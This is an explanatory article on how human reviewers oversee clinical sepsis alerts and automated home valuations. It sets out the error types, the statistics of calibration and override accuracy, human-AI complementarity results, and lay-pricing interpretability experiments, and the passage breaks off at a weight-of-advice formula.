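# Human oversight of decision-support systems in medicine and housing valuation: what users can meaningfully check

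## What these systems produce and what their reviewers are asked to do

A decision-support system is software that gives a person a prediction or recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. Hospitals use these systems to identify patients who may be getting worse. Mortgage lenders use them to value the homes that secure their loans, and property websites use them to publish estimated house prices. The outputs are sometimes wrong, and the usual safeguard is a reviewer, a person who sees the output and can accept, change or reject it. The law requires a reviewer in some settings.

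This definition excludes software that acts on its own. In *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, Liu and Liu (2026) propose a five-level scale for hospital systems. At the lower three levels, the software informs, advises, or prepares an order that a clinician must authorize for that particular patient. At the upper two, it acts without case-by-case authorization. Only the lower three count as decision support here.

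### From a patient's chart to an alert

Sepsis is a runaway reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs. Early antibiotics and fluids lower the risk of death, so hospitals want to find it before it becomes obvious. The Epic Sepsis Model, a product of the medical-record software company Epic Systems, is designed to help them do this. In August 2025, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals used the second version of the model, and more than 100 organizations still used the first, according to Epic's own count, reported by Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

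The inputs are data that staff have entered or devices have recorded, such as temperature, pulse, laboratory results and diagnoses. The first version, released in 2018, used logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the products to get a total z, and converts z into a number between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Anyone with the list of weights could work out how much a faster pulse raised the number. The second version, from 2022, uses gradient-boosted trees, which are a long series of small flowcharts ("pulse above 110? white cell count above 12?"). The developer's software fits each flowchart to the errors left by the earlier ones. The model adds the flowcharts' results together, and no short list of weights can describe the whole calculation.

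The second version takes in 66 features and produces a new score for every patient every 15 minutes, according to Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Epic's score runs from 0 to 100 and only places patients from lower to higher risk, so a patient at 30 does not necessarily have a 30% chance of sepsis. It is therefore not a risk score in the strict sense, which is a model's estimate of the probability that a person will have a given outcome, such as sepsis or loan default.

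A nurse with several patients cannot watch scores that change every 15 minutes, so the hospital sets a threshold at which a score triggers an alert. A lower threshold catches more of the patients who will develop sepsis but also interrupts staff over more of those who will not. Epic recommended 25 for a first evaluation and leaves the final choice to each health system. In the four systems that Wong and colleagues examined, the threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14, 29, 35 or 37. With those thresholds, a score of 30 would have triggered an alert in two of the systems but not in the other two.

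What the nurse sees next also varies. Fixler, Oliaro and colleagues (2023), in *Alert to Action*, describe the alert at Ochsner Health, a hospital group based in Louisiana, which began its rollout in 2021 with Epic's earlier model. Ochsner sorted patients into four risk bands and interrupted staff only for the top two, with an orange alert for high risk and a red one for very high. The alert displayed vital signs and laboratory values from the chart and highlighted the abnormal ones. The nurse then had to answer three questions in order:

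1. Do the patient's symptoms suggest a possible infection?
2. Does the patient have at least two of the listed signs?
3. Does the patient have any of the listed organ problems, other than from a chronic condition?

Three "yes" answers led to a prompt to start a nursing protocol. The protocol allowed the nurse to order a lactate test (a blood test that helps show how severe the illness is), check vital signs more often and start a timer visible to the whole team. The nurse could also decline, for instance because the patient was already getting appropriate treatment. A single "no", even a mistaken one, silenced further alerts for 24 hours.

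### From property records to a loan

A loan officer reviewing an application may see a value for the applicant's home produced by an automated valuation model (AVM). This computer model estimates a property's market value from recorded data such as floor area, bathrooms, lot size, tax assessments and earlier sale prices. The lender needs the value because it can sell the home if the borrower stops paying. Six US agencies observed in the Federal Register's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024) that the mortgage industry was using AVMs "with increasing frequency".

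Bank regulators sort these models into hedonic models, index models and blends of the two in the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Appraisal and Evaluation Guidelines*, a joint document of five agencies from 2010. A hedonic model prices a home from its features. In its simplest form it is a regression:

price = b₀ + b₁ × floor area + b₂ × bathrooms + … + error

The modeler uses software to find the coefficients (the b's) that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between predicted and actual prices in a large set of past sales. Suppose the result is a base of $50,000, plus $200 per square foot, plus $15,000 per bathroom. The predicted price of a 1,500-square-foot home with two bathrooms is then $50,000 + $300,000 + $30,000, or $380,000. The $15,000 is the typical price difference between homes that differ by one bathroom and match on everything else in the equation. Damp walls are not in the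 equation, so their effect ends up in the error term or in the coefficient of something that tends to go with damp, such as age.

Most AVMs also rely on comparable sales. According to AmeriSave, a lender, the software looks up the property, finds similar ones that sold recently in the same area, and adjusts for the differences. With the coefficients above, a neighboring house that sold for $400,000 but has one more bathroom implies a value of $385,000, and one that sold for $352,000 but is 100 square feet smaller implies $372,000. The model then averages these figures, usually giving more weight to the closest matches. Appraisers do much the same by hand.

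An index model uses homes that have sold more than once to estimate how far prices in the area have moved, then applies that change to the home's last sale price. It does not use the home's features, so a house that sold for $300,000 before a 25% rise is valued at $375,000, even if the owner has since extended it or let it fall into disrepair.

For loans between $10,000 and $500,000, the US lender CMG Home Loans first uses an automated valuation model (AVM), which produces a value and a forecast standard deviation. The forecast standard deviation is the provider's estimate of how far, in percent, the true price is likely to lie from that value. If it is 20 or less, the lender accepts the valuation. On a $400,000 estimate, a figure of 20 means that roughly two sales in three should fall between $320,000 and $480,000, assuming errors follow a bell curve. If the figure is above 20, the lender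 applies the same test to a second AVM from another company. If both fail, a collateral analyst, an employee who specializes in property values, reviews the case by hand. If that fails too, the lender offers a full appraisal. The borrower can also ask for an appraisal at any point, and loans above $500,000 always need one.

The analyst sees only the homes for which the models' stated uncertainty is too high, so a badly wrong value with a small stated uncertainty goes through without review. In the guidelines, regulators warn that vendors' confidence scores follow no common standard and that a lender has to learn how each one relates to actual accuracy.

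### Who reviews, and what they know

The same guidelines limit the loan officer's role as a reviewer. Lenders should keep valuation and its review separate from the staff who bring in loans, whose pay may depend on loan volume and who could gain from a high valuation. At a small or rural bank, the loan officer may be the only person able to do the review, but must then abstain from approving the loan. Elsewhere, the review is done by analysts or by state-licensed or certified appraisers, who should know the type of property and the local market.

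Clinical reviewers also differ in how much relevant experience they have. A ward nurse or general hospital doctor deals with many conditions in a day and may see few cases of sepsis in a month, while a specialist in intensive care or infectious disease sees far more. A radiologist checking the suspicious areas that a program marks on an image has years of experience reading scans.

Patients and home sellers may have little to compare these numbers with. A patient may hear a risk figure only from a doctor, and most people buy or sell a home perhaps once in ten years, as Malik and Manzoor (2023) point out in *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*. But owners know things about their homes that no database holds. *AVM Consumer Assistance*, from the AVM provider Cotality, cautions that an AVM involves no inspection, so the value may leave out major upgrades missing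 from public records. It also advises borrowers to check that the report has the right address, which they can do without knowing what an extra bathroom is worth.

Domain knowledge is knowledge of the subject of the decision, such as medicine or a local property market. A doctor can have plenty of it and know nothing about how the model works. For example, Wong and colleagues note that the first Epic model used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, and the order can raise the score. The doctor may then take the higher score for a second opinion, when it partly reflects the doctor's own suspicion. Medical training would not reveal this. The developer's engineers would know it, but they could not tell from the bedside whether the patient was ill.

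Automated house valuations have the same problem. *What is a Zestimate?*, a guide from the property website Zillow, describes the company's automated valuation model (AVM), a neural network (a model built from many layers of weighted sums) that covers more than 120 million US homes. Once a home goes on sale, its list price becomes one of the model's inputs. Zillow says the estimate does not simply copy that price. Still, if a seller asks for $450,000 and the estimate then moves toward that figure, the change is weaker independent confirmation of the price than it seems. Listing data do make the estimates more accurate. In November 2026, half of Zillow's estimates were within 1.80% of the final sale price for listed homes, and within 7.21% for unlisted homes.

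### What an explanation adds to the number

Developers often add an explanation meant to show what the output is based on. The invented examples below show what the main forms look like in use.

| Form of explanation | What the reviewer might see |
|---|---|
| Visible coefficients | "Each bathroom adds $15,000; each square foot adds $200." |
| Feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the credit for the output | "Score 41. Lactate +12, pulse +7, age +4." |
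| Highlighted image regions | A chest X-ray with a colored patch over the lower left lung |
| Similar cases | Three nearby homes that sold this spring, with photographs and prices |
| Counterfactual | "Had the home one bathroom fewer, the estimate would be $365,000." |
| Written rationale | "Pulse has risen and blood pressure has fallen over six hours, which suggests infection." |

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes a simplified form of attribution already in use at the bedside. Emergency nurses at the University of California San Diego receive an alert that lists the model's top reasons. The nurse can reply that there is no suspected infection, that treatment or tests are in progress, or that a doctor will be notified immediately. The model also labels a case "indeterminate" when the data look too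 unlike its training examples, so the nurse can learn something about its limits that a list of reasons would not show.

The forms of explanation differ in how closely they follow the computation. A plain regression calculates the price directly from its coefficients, so a reviewer could reproduce it with a calculator. An attribution for boosted trees or a neural network is a summary computed by a separate procedure, and different procedures can attribute the result to the inputs differently. A written rationale may come from a language model, which can write a plausible account that does not match how the score was produced. An explanation can also describe the computation accurately when the input is wrong, for example when someone has entered a pulse reading in the wrong patient's chart.

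### What counts as a review

Over-reliance means accepting the system's output when it is wrong. A nurse who starts treatment on a false alarm has over-relied, and so has one who misses a septic patient because she took the lack of an alert as reassurance. Under-reliance means rejecting the output when it is right, as when a nurse dismisses a true alert because the last five were false. An override is any decision to depart from the output, whether or not it turns out well.

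Automation bias is a reviewer's tendency to reach a decision by following an automated recommendation instead of looking for and weighing other evidence. An analyst who approves a correct valuation without opening the photographs may well have shown this bias. Because it did no harm in that case, counting errors alone would not detect it.

A review is meaningful when the reviewer has the information, knowledge, time and authority to find and fix errors, and fixes more errors than they introduce. Even a conscientious reviewer can fail the last condition. Suppose 10 valuations in 100 are badly off, and the reviewer repairs four of them but spoils six of the 90 good ones. The lender now has 12 bad valuations instead of 10. A reviewer can also have some of the other requirements and lack one. A home seller on Zillow knows about the new kitchen and can enter it, but nobody can manually change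 the estimate for a single home. A nurse has the authority to dismiss an alert but may have only seconds to judge it.

A person who signs off on an output may not have checked the output itself. The Ochsner nurse who answers three questions has checked the patient for signs of infection and organ trouble, which is valuable, but has not checked the score or the threshold behind the alert. A loan officer who approves a loan based on an AVM value may have checked the borrower's income carefully without checking the value. US bank regulators require more than a signature. Since a change published in the Federal Register (2019), home loans of $400,000 or less can proceed on an "evaluation", which is less extensive than an appraisal. Under the Federal Reserve guidelines, the evaluation must still address the property's actual condition and cannot assume that it is "average". Where the rules require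 an appraisal, an AVM result signed by an appraiser does not qualify.

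## Which errors can be seen in a single case: the theory

Reviewers see cases one at a time. A nurse has one patient and one alert, and an analyst has one house and one estimate. Some errors can be seen in a single case, but others cannot, however skilled the reviewer is. The table sorts seven kinds of error by what it takes to find them, with invented examples.

| Error | In medicine | In housing | What it takes to find it |
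|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong input data | The chart contains another patient's lab result | The tax record lists two bathrooms, but the house has three | One case, if the reviewer compares the record with the patient or house |
| Relevant facts the model never had | A daughter says her father has been confused since breakfast, and nobody has charted it | The walls are damp | One case, if the reviewer asks or looks |
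| An unusual case | A transplant patient takes drugs that mask the usual signs of infection | A converted chapel stands on a street of ordinary houses | One case, if the reviewer knows what is ordinary |
| Poor calibration | Of patients scored at 10%, 15% develop sepsis | Two sales in three should fall within 10% of the estimate, but only half do | The outcomes of many cases |
| Decline over time | The hospital switches to a new lactate test, and the scores become less accurate | Prices turn down while the model still relies on last year's sales | The outcomes of many cases, compared by date |
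| Bias against a group | The alert misses more cases among patients who speak little English | Estimates run low in mostly Black neighborhoods | The outcomes of many cases, compared by group |
| A wrong target | The model predicts the cost of care in place of illness | The model predicts appraised values in place of sale prices | Knowledge of how the developers built the model |

Reviewers have the clearest advantage when they know facts that the model lacks. Experimenters have also created this situation deliberately. Unusual cases are harder, because the reviewer has to suspect that the training data contained few similar ones. Nurses using the San Diego sepsis alert get that hint from its "indeterminate" label.

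Bias is hard to see from a single case because a low estimate for one home in a mostly Black neighborhood may be correct. To detect it, someone has to compare estimates with sale prices across many homes. Software can do part of this work. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) proposes a monitor that alerts the reviewer to a possibly unfair output, but the reviewer must still decide whether the warning is right.

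If developers train a model to predict the wrong outcome, even a thorough check of a single case won't reveal the error. For example, a model can accurately predict health care costs from correct inputs and still rank a sick patient as low priority because that patient has received little care. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found this fault in a program used by US health systems. To spot it, a reviewer has to know what the developers trained the model to predict.

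### How many patients it takes to test a 10% risk

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Suppose a model gives a group of patients a 10% risk of sepsis and their true risk is 15%. One patient's outcome is almost no evidence for or against this error, because sepsis is 1.5 times as likely at a true risk of 15% as at 10%, and staying well is 0.94 times as likely.

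A one-sample test compares the share of patients who develop sepsis with the stated 10%. By convention, the tester accepts a 5% chance of rejecting a score that is in fact right (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting the error if it exists (the power). The number of patients needed is

n = [1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90) + 0.84 × √(0.15 × 0.85)]² / (0.15 − 0.10)²

n = (0.588 + 0.300)² / 0.0025 ≈ 315

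The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the bell-curve values for the 5% and the 80%. The square roots measure how widely single outcomes scatter around the average. A group of 315 should have about 32 cases of sepsis if the score is correct and about 47 if the true risk is 15%. The tester would reject the score at 42 or more cases.

All 315 patients must have had that score. A nurse who met one such patient a week would need six years, and would have to find out what happened to each of them. Treatment also distorts the count, because a patient who avoids sepsis thanks to early antibiotics makes the score look too high. Larger errors can be detected with fewer patients. If the true risk were 30%, about 24 would be enough. A hospital that pools its records can run either test far faster than any one staff member.

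### When review raises accuracy

Whether a reviewer repairs more outputs than they spoil depends partly on how accurate the system already is. Let e be the system's error rate, h the share of its errors that the reviewer puts right, and f the share of its right outputs that the reviewer spoils. Accuracy is 1 − e without review and (1 − e)(1 − f) + e·h with it. Review therefore raises accuracy only if

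e·h > (1 − e)·f

Take a reviewer who corrects 40% of errors and spoils 5% of right outputs:

| Accuracy of the system alone | Gained from corrections | Lost to spoiled outputs | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 points | 4 points | 84% |
| 90% | 4 points | 4.5 points | 89.5% |
| 95% | 2 points | 4.75 points | 92.25% |

The same reviewer improves a system if its error rate is above f/(f + h), here 11.1%, and makes it worse if the rate is lower. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes a hypothetical hospital tool, DocBot, that is right in 90% of cases and is checked by doctors who are right in 80%. Those doctors would improve on DocBot only if h were more than nine times f.

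Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) reach the same condition in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* by counting correct and wrong overrides. For yes-or-no decisions, final accuracy minus the system's accuracy equals the share of all decisions that are correctly overridden minus the share that are wrongly overridden. The number of overrides alone is therefore a poor guide to final accuracy. If a system is right on seven cases in ten and the reviewer overrides three, final accuracy can be anything from 40% to 100%, depending on which three. With house prices, a reviewer can rightly reject a value and then replace it with a worse one, so h must count only the errors that the reviewer repairs.

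*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) measured these quantities with used cars. In the study, 240 people in Germany and Austria, none of them professional dealers or appraisers, judged asking prices with advice that was right 75% of the time. They overrode the advice in 30.5% of trials. Wrong advice accounted for 9.7 percentage points of this and right advice for 20.8, so participants overrode about 39% of wrong advice (h) and 28% of right advice (f). Their accuracy was 63.9%, below the 75% they would have reached by accepting all the advice. At those override rates, review would have improved accuracy only if the advice had been right less than about 58% of the time.

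The formula treats all errors as equally serious, but they rarely are. If correcting a missed case of sepsis does five times as much good as changing a right output to a wrong one does harm, the reviewer in the table is worth having even with the 95% system. The values of h and f also change when the system changes. Schoeffer and colleagues cite evidence that people rely too much on accurate systems and too little on inaccurate ones.

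The two rates also tend to move together. Gaube and colleagues' *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats the search for faulty outputs as signal detection, the task of picking out a signal from noise. Here h is the hit rate and f is the false-alarm rate. A reviewer who simply becomes more suspicious raises both. To raise h alone, the reviewer needs cues that differ between right and wrong outputs, an interface that makes the cues noticeable, and enough time to notice them.

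### Two standards of success

Review can be judged by either of two standards. The reviewer and system together should beat the system alone if the decision is whether to add a reviewer, and should do at least as well as the unaided person if it is whether to add the system. A hospital that will never let software make diagnoses alone may care mainly about the second standard. The car buyers did not meet the first, and the experiment could not test the second because it had no group without advice.

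Complementary performance means that a human and an algorithm together do better than either does alone. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) illustrates this with doctors who grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. Doctors alone are off by 0.75 grades on average and the algorithm by 0.5. Patients come in two equally common types, A and B. The doctor's final grade is a weighted average of the doctor's own judgment and the algorithm's.

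| Scenario | Doctor's error (A, B) | Algorithm's error (A, B) | Weight on doctor (A, B) | Joint error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor relies on the worse party | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 90%, 10% | 0.79 |
| Doctor leans toward the better party | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 25%, 75% | 0.53 |
| Same weights, more contrasting errors | 1.15, 0.35 | 0.20, 0.80 | 25%, 75% | 0.45 |

Only the bottom row is complementary. The middle row meets the standard of the unaided doctor and just misses that of the algorithm alone.

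Donahue and colleagues assume that the joint error for each type of patient lies between the doctor's and the algorithm's. They then prove that complementary performance is impossible if one party is at least as good on every type, if both parties' error rates are the same across all types, or if the doctor always gives the algorithm the same weight. When the algorithm is better on average, the exact condition is

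(H − A) × average weight on the doctor < Cov(weight on the doctor, algorithm's relative disadvantage)

H and A are the average errors of the human and the algorithm. The relative disadvantage is the algorithm's error on a type of case minus its average error, less the same difference for the doctor. The covariance (Cov) is large when doctors trust themselves most on the cases where the algorithm does comparatively badly. In the bottom row, the left side is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 and the covariance is 0.175, so the joint error is 0.05 lower than the algorithm's. In the middle row, the covariance is only 0.10.

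Donahue and colleagues show that, under the same assumptions, complementary performance always leaves at least one type of patient worse off than with the doctor alone. In the bottom row, the error for type B rises from 0.35 to 0.46. If type B were mostly patients of one ethnic group, the hospital would have improved its average while increasing the error for those patients.

Doctors can meet the covariance condition only if they know when to trust whom, and confidence is a poor guide to that. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, consider two or more parties who each give well-calibrated probabilities. They prove that any fixed rule for turning those probabilities into a yes or no will sometimes do worse than the least accurate party, unless it practically always follows the same one. An invented group of 15 patients shows how this can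 happen:

| Patients | Doctor's probability of sepsis | System's probability of sepsis | Patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 90% | 90% | 9 |
| 4 | 40% | 40% | 2 |
| 1 | 90% | 40% | 0 |
| 1 | 40% | 90% | 0 |

The doctor and the system are both perfectly calibrated. Nine of the ten patients whom the doctor puts at 90% have sepsis, as do two of the five at 40%, and the same is true for the system. If each calls sepsis above 50%, each is right about 12 of the 15 patients. They disagree about two patients, neither of whom has sepsis. Averaging their probabilities gives 65% for both, so the team wrongly calls sepsis twice and is right about only 11 patients. Following whichever party is more confident gives the same result.

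The theorem's one exception is that a party who is certain, and calibrated, can safely overrule the other. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest giving one party the decision and letting the other override only obvious errors. A wrong bathroom count in a house valuation would justify an override, but a doctor's 95% confidence that the system is wrong would not. To allow overrides in less obvious cases, a hospital needs records of how doctor and system have performed on the same cases, or some assurance that their errors are independent. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) adds that when the two parties' information overlaps heavily, weak systems make people's decisions worse and very strong ones do better alone. Person and system together can outperform either alone only when the system's strength is between these extremes, in a range that shrinks as the overlap grows.

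All these results compare averages. In *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario (2026) applies a stricter test, which requires the joint answer to improve on whichever party was better in each case. A reviewer who only picks one of the two answers can at best tie. Blending the answers can beat both when the outcome is a number. If an AVM estimates $420,000, an appraiser estimates $380,000 and the house sells for $400,000, the average is closer than either estimate. This isn't possible when the outcome is yes or no. If a doctor puts the probability of sepsis at 60%, the system puts it at 80% and the patient turns out to have sepsis, every figure between them is further from the truth than 80%. Ferrario defends this test for high-stakes work such as triage, but it is severe because nobody knows beforehand which party will be closer.

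### Whether an explanation lets the reviewer check the answer

Developers hope that explanations will help reviewers tell right outputs from wrong ones. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation leads to complementary performance (the user and system together doing better than either alone) only to the extent that it lets the user verify the answer. In the paper's example, a system reports that a maze has a way through and draws the path. Finding a path may take a long search, but a user can check in seconds whether a drawn one crosses a wall. This check can confirm that a way through exists, but a bad path does not prove that there is none.

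Most explanations of risk scores and house prices do not let users verify the recommendation. "Lactate +12, pulse +7" accounts for the score, but a nurse who has read it still does not know whether the patient has sepsis. Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier experiments by whether the explanation allowed verification and whether complementary performance followed. In 21 of them, including apartment pricing and sepsis treatment, neither was the case. All five tasks in which the explanation allowed verification showed complementary performance. The other three showed it without verification, but in those tasks the recommendation and a confidence score had been enough to produce it without any explanation.

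That pattern is striking, but it is weak evidence because Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves, after the experimental results were reported, and they describe verifiability as a matter of degree. The five successes also came from mazes and question answering, which have definite answers, so the type of task may account for the success as much as the explanations do.

Another objection is that an explanation may expose a mistake even if it can't prove the answer right. If a program diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a spot outside the lung, the radiologist has good reason to distrust the diagnosis. Fok and Weld accept this but expect it to be rare, because systems often go wrong for plausible reasons. A bad reason can also accompany a right answer, so the radiologist still has to read the scan from scratch. Their reply is less convincing when the input data are wrong. An owner who sees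 the wrong number of bathrooms in the explanation can correct the record and get a new estimate, even without being able to verify the price itself.

Some outputs also cannot be verified when the decision is due. For example, no examination can confirm at that point that a patient's risk of sepsis is 10%, and the estimate may have been right even if the patient develops sepsis. Fok and Weld therefore prefer to judge reliance by strategy, which makes accepting an output appropriate if the system could be expected to do better than the person. Someone who is right 60% of the time acts sensibly in accepting advice that is right 99.999% of the time, even in the rare case where the advice is wrong. The usual definition counts that case as over-reliance. To judge by strategy, a reviewer needs to know more about the system's past accuracy, and an explanation of one output seldom includes that information.

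Explanations can also raise accuracy without any verification, by persuading people to accept advice that is usually better than their own judgment. In the used-car study by Mishra and colleagues, written explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, while correction of wrong advice went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Some participants also saw separate assessments based on the photographs and on the specifications. When the two assessments agreed, people who saw them corrected 25.0% of wrong advice, compared with 37.5% for people who did not, even though the researchers had ensured that agreement did not indicate whether the advice was right. With both the explanations and the separate assessments, accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.9% and the correction rate fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. A manager who tracked only accuracy would conclude that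 review had improved, although people had become less likely to correct an error. Mishra and colleagues point out that the additions described how the system had reached its advice and offered no new evidence about the car.

Fok and Weld limit their claim to single decisions. Developers and auditors can use explanations across many cases to find a model that relies on a misleading pattern. This approach suits errors that no reviewer could find in a single case.

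### What the reviewer needs besides a visible error

A reviewer may be able to see an error and still not correct it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk, and propose four conditions that a person must meet to do this effectively:

- **Causal power.** The person can change the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work fails this condition, as does an override that colleagues ignore by default.
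- **Epistemic access.** The person knows enough about the situation to recognize a risk and choose an action that reduces it. This includes what the system is doing and what an intervention would cause. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
- **Self-control.** The person can decide on an action and carry it out. Exhaustion undermines this, and so does a job so dull that no normal person could keep paying attention.
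- **Fitting intentions.** The person wants to reduce the risk. A hiring manager who must both prevent unfairness and invite only the strongest-looking candidates has conflicting aims.

According to Sterz and colleagues, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. The conditions can therefore be used to judge whether oversight is fair to reviewers as well as whether it is safe. For example, a nurse who could not have known that a score was badly calibrated is not to blame for trusting it.

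The conditions depend on the workplace as much as on the person. Reviewers can lose epistemic access if they have only a few seconds per alert, and they lose causal power if the option to override disappears quickly. Accountability may make reviewers look more carefully if they must justify their decisions, but it may lead them to let a doubtful output stand if they must file a report after every override. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts the four conditions and adds advice from research on work design. Designers cannot prevent bad intentions, but they can make the job meaningful enough that people want to do it well.

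How much knowledge or power is "sufficient" depends on the setting, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave it open. An employer can therefore check in advance that an override button works or that shifts are short enough, but can only find out whether a reviewer knows enough to correct more outputs than they spoil by counting h and f. Training the reviewer in medicine or property values does not provide epistemic access to poor calibration, decline or bias, because the evidence for these is in other people's cases. Someone has to collect the outcomes of those cases and show them to the reviewer, or take over that part of the check. Otherwise, as In-Mind warns, patients may trust a diagnosis more because a doctor approved it, even though the approval did not make it more accurate.

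## Experiments in which lay people price homes with a model's help

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation of a house price rarely lets anyone verify the price. If they are right, explanations should do little to help people catch a bad estimate. Home pricing is convenient for testing this because sale prices are on record and most adults have some idea of what makes a home expensive. Researchers can also show different people the same estimate with different explanations, so any difference in their answers comes from the explanation.

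*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018; peer-reviewed version 2021) reports four experiments in which 3,800 lay people priced homes with a model's help. The participants were US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The researchers preregistered the experiments, putting their hypotheses on record before collecting the data.

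### One price shown in four ways

The apartments came from sales on the Upper West Side of Manhattan between 2013 and 2015. Every participant saw the same eight facts about each one: bedrooms, bathrooms, square footage, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. Four groups also saw a price from a linear regression. The simpler version of the model used two of the eight facts:

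price = −$260,000 + $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet

The other version kept these three numbers and added coefficients for the remaining six facts. The models explained 82% of the variation in prices. For the ordinary apartments in the experiment, both gave the same price when rounded to the nearest $100,000. Four groups of participants therefore saw identical predictions, but they differed in whether they believed the model used two features or eight, and in whether they saw its coefficients or only the result. A fifth group had no model.

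Participants first practiced on 10 apartments and learned what each had sold for. They then priced 12 new ones without feedback. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw the prediction, and gave their own estimate of the sale price. How well a person anticipates the model is measured by the gap between the guess and the prediction, and how closely they follow it by the gap between the prediction and their own estimate.

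Even on the ten ordinary test apartments, the two-feature model was off by an average of about $178,000 before rounding. It valued one three-bedroom apartment at $1.97 million that had sold for $2.53 million. Participants had little chance of spotting an error like that from eight facts, so a fair test of detection needed a mistake that an attentive person could see. The researchers found one by reading the coefficients. The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. They made up an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, for which the two-feature model gives

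−$260,000 + 3 × $350,000 + 726 × $1,000 = $1,516,000

Participants saw a model price of $1.5 million for the one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment. With one bathroom, the model would have priced it at $816,000, so the two extra bathrooms nearly doubled the price. The apartment had no sale price, so the exact size of the error is unknown. The researchers also used a real apartment with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. The two-feature model priced it at $1,190,000, but it had sold for $649,000. Both apartments came at the end of the test because people tend to lose faith in a model after seeing it make a mistake.

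### Who corrected the three-bathroom apartment

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did not predict which group would do better. People who understand a model may be quicker to see where it fails, but they may also be more willing to accept its predictions. The table shows the results for the three-bathroom apartment.

| Experiment | Participants | What the researchers changed | Did people who saw the coefficients correct the price less? |
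|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | Yes: F(1, 994) = 8.81, p = 0.003 |
| 2 | 750 | Divided prices by ten | Yes: t(594) = −4.16, p < 0.001 |
| 3 | 1,000 | Had people price every apartment before they heard of the model | No clear difference: t(798) = −0.19, p = 0.847 |
| 4, without a warning | 397 | Dropped the step of guessing the model's prediction | Yes: t(393) = −3.65, p < 0.001 |
| 4, with a warning | 403 | Also displayed a message about the unusual layout | No clear difference: t(401) = −0.004, p = 0.996 |

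F and t measure the size of a difference relative to the scatter in the answers, and p is the probability of a difference at least that large if the presentation had no effect. The second experiment tested whether New York prices had confused people from elsewhere. The results were much the same when a bathroom was worth $35,000 instead of $350,000.

Visible coefficients helped people anticipate the model's predictions. In the first experiment, those who saw the two-feature formula guessed its predictions more accurately than the other groups (t(994) = −12.06, p < 0.001), and the result held in the second experiment (t(594) = −10.41, p < 0.001). But on ordinary apartments they did not follow the model more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model (t(994) = 0.67, p = 0.5, and t(594) = 0.49, p = 0.626). They reported more confidence in the model in the first experiment,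 by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but not in the second.

On the ordinary apartments, people with a model made smaller errors than people without one (t(1245) = 15.28, p < 0.001), but larger errors than the model alone, so they would have done better by following it more closely. But on the real two-bathroom apartment, people with a model corrected only part of its error. Their prices were closer to the sale price than the model's, but further from it than those of people who had never seen its prediction (t(1245) = −7.99, p < 0.001).

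The two-bathroom apartment provides weaker evidence on the effect of the coefficients. In the first experiment, people who saw the coefficients made larger errors on this apartment (F(1, 994) = 31.98, p < 0.001) but did not stay significantly closer to the model's price (F(1, 994) = 1.38, p = 0.24). These results are hard to reconcile, because an estimate between the sale price and the model's prediction gets closer to one by as much as it moves away from the other. The three-bathroom result, which appeared in three separate samples, is much more secure.

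On ordinary apartments, the group that saw all eight coefficients was the least able to anticipate the model's predictions, strayed furthest from them and made the largest pricing errors (t(994) = 2.68, p = 0.007 in the first experiment and t(594) = 4.78, p < 0.001 in the second). The researchers made this comparison after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than the preregistered tests, although the result was similar in both experiments.

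### Why more detail led to fewer corrections

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose two causes. One is information overload, in which a screen full of coefficients leaves people too little attention to notice that the apartment has three bathrooms but only one bedroom. The other is anchoring, in which a number people have already seen pulls their next estimate toward it.

The guessing step could have anchored participants' prices. In the first two experiments, participants set their own price with their guess of the model's prediction still on the screen. Those who had the formula could work out that the model would predict about $1.5 million, so they had a very high number in view. Those without it guessed lower, apparently because they wrongly assumed that the model would allow for such an odd layout, and this gave them a more sensible starting point.

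The third experiment replaced that number with the participant's own first price. Participants priced all 12 apartments before they heard of any model, then went through them again with its predictions. This also let the researchers calculate the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance to the model's price that a person moves:

weight of advice = |final price − first price| / |model's price − first price|

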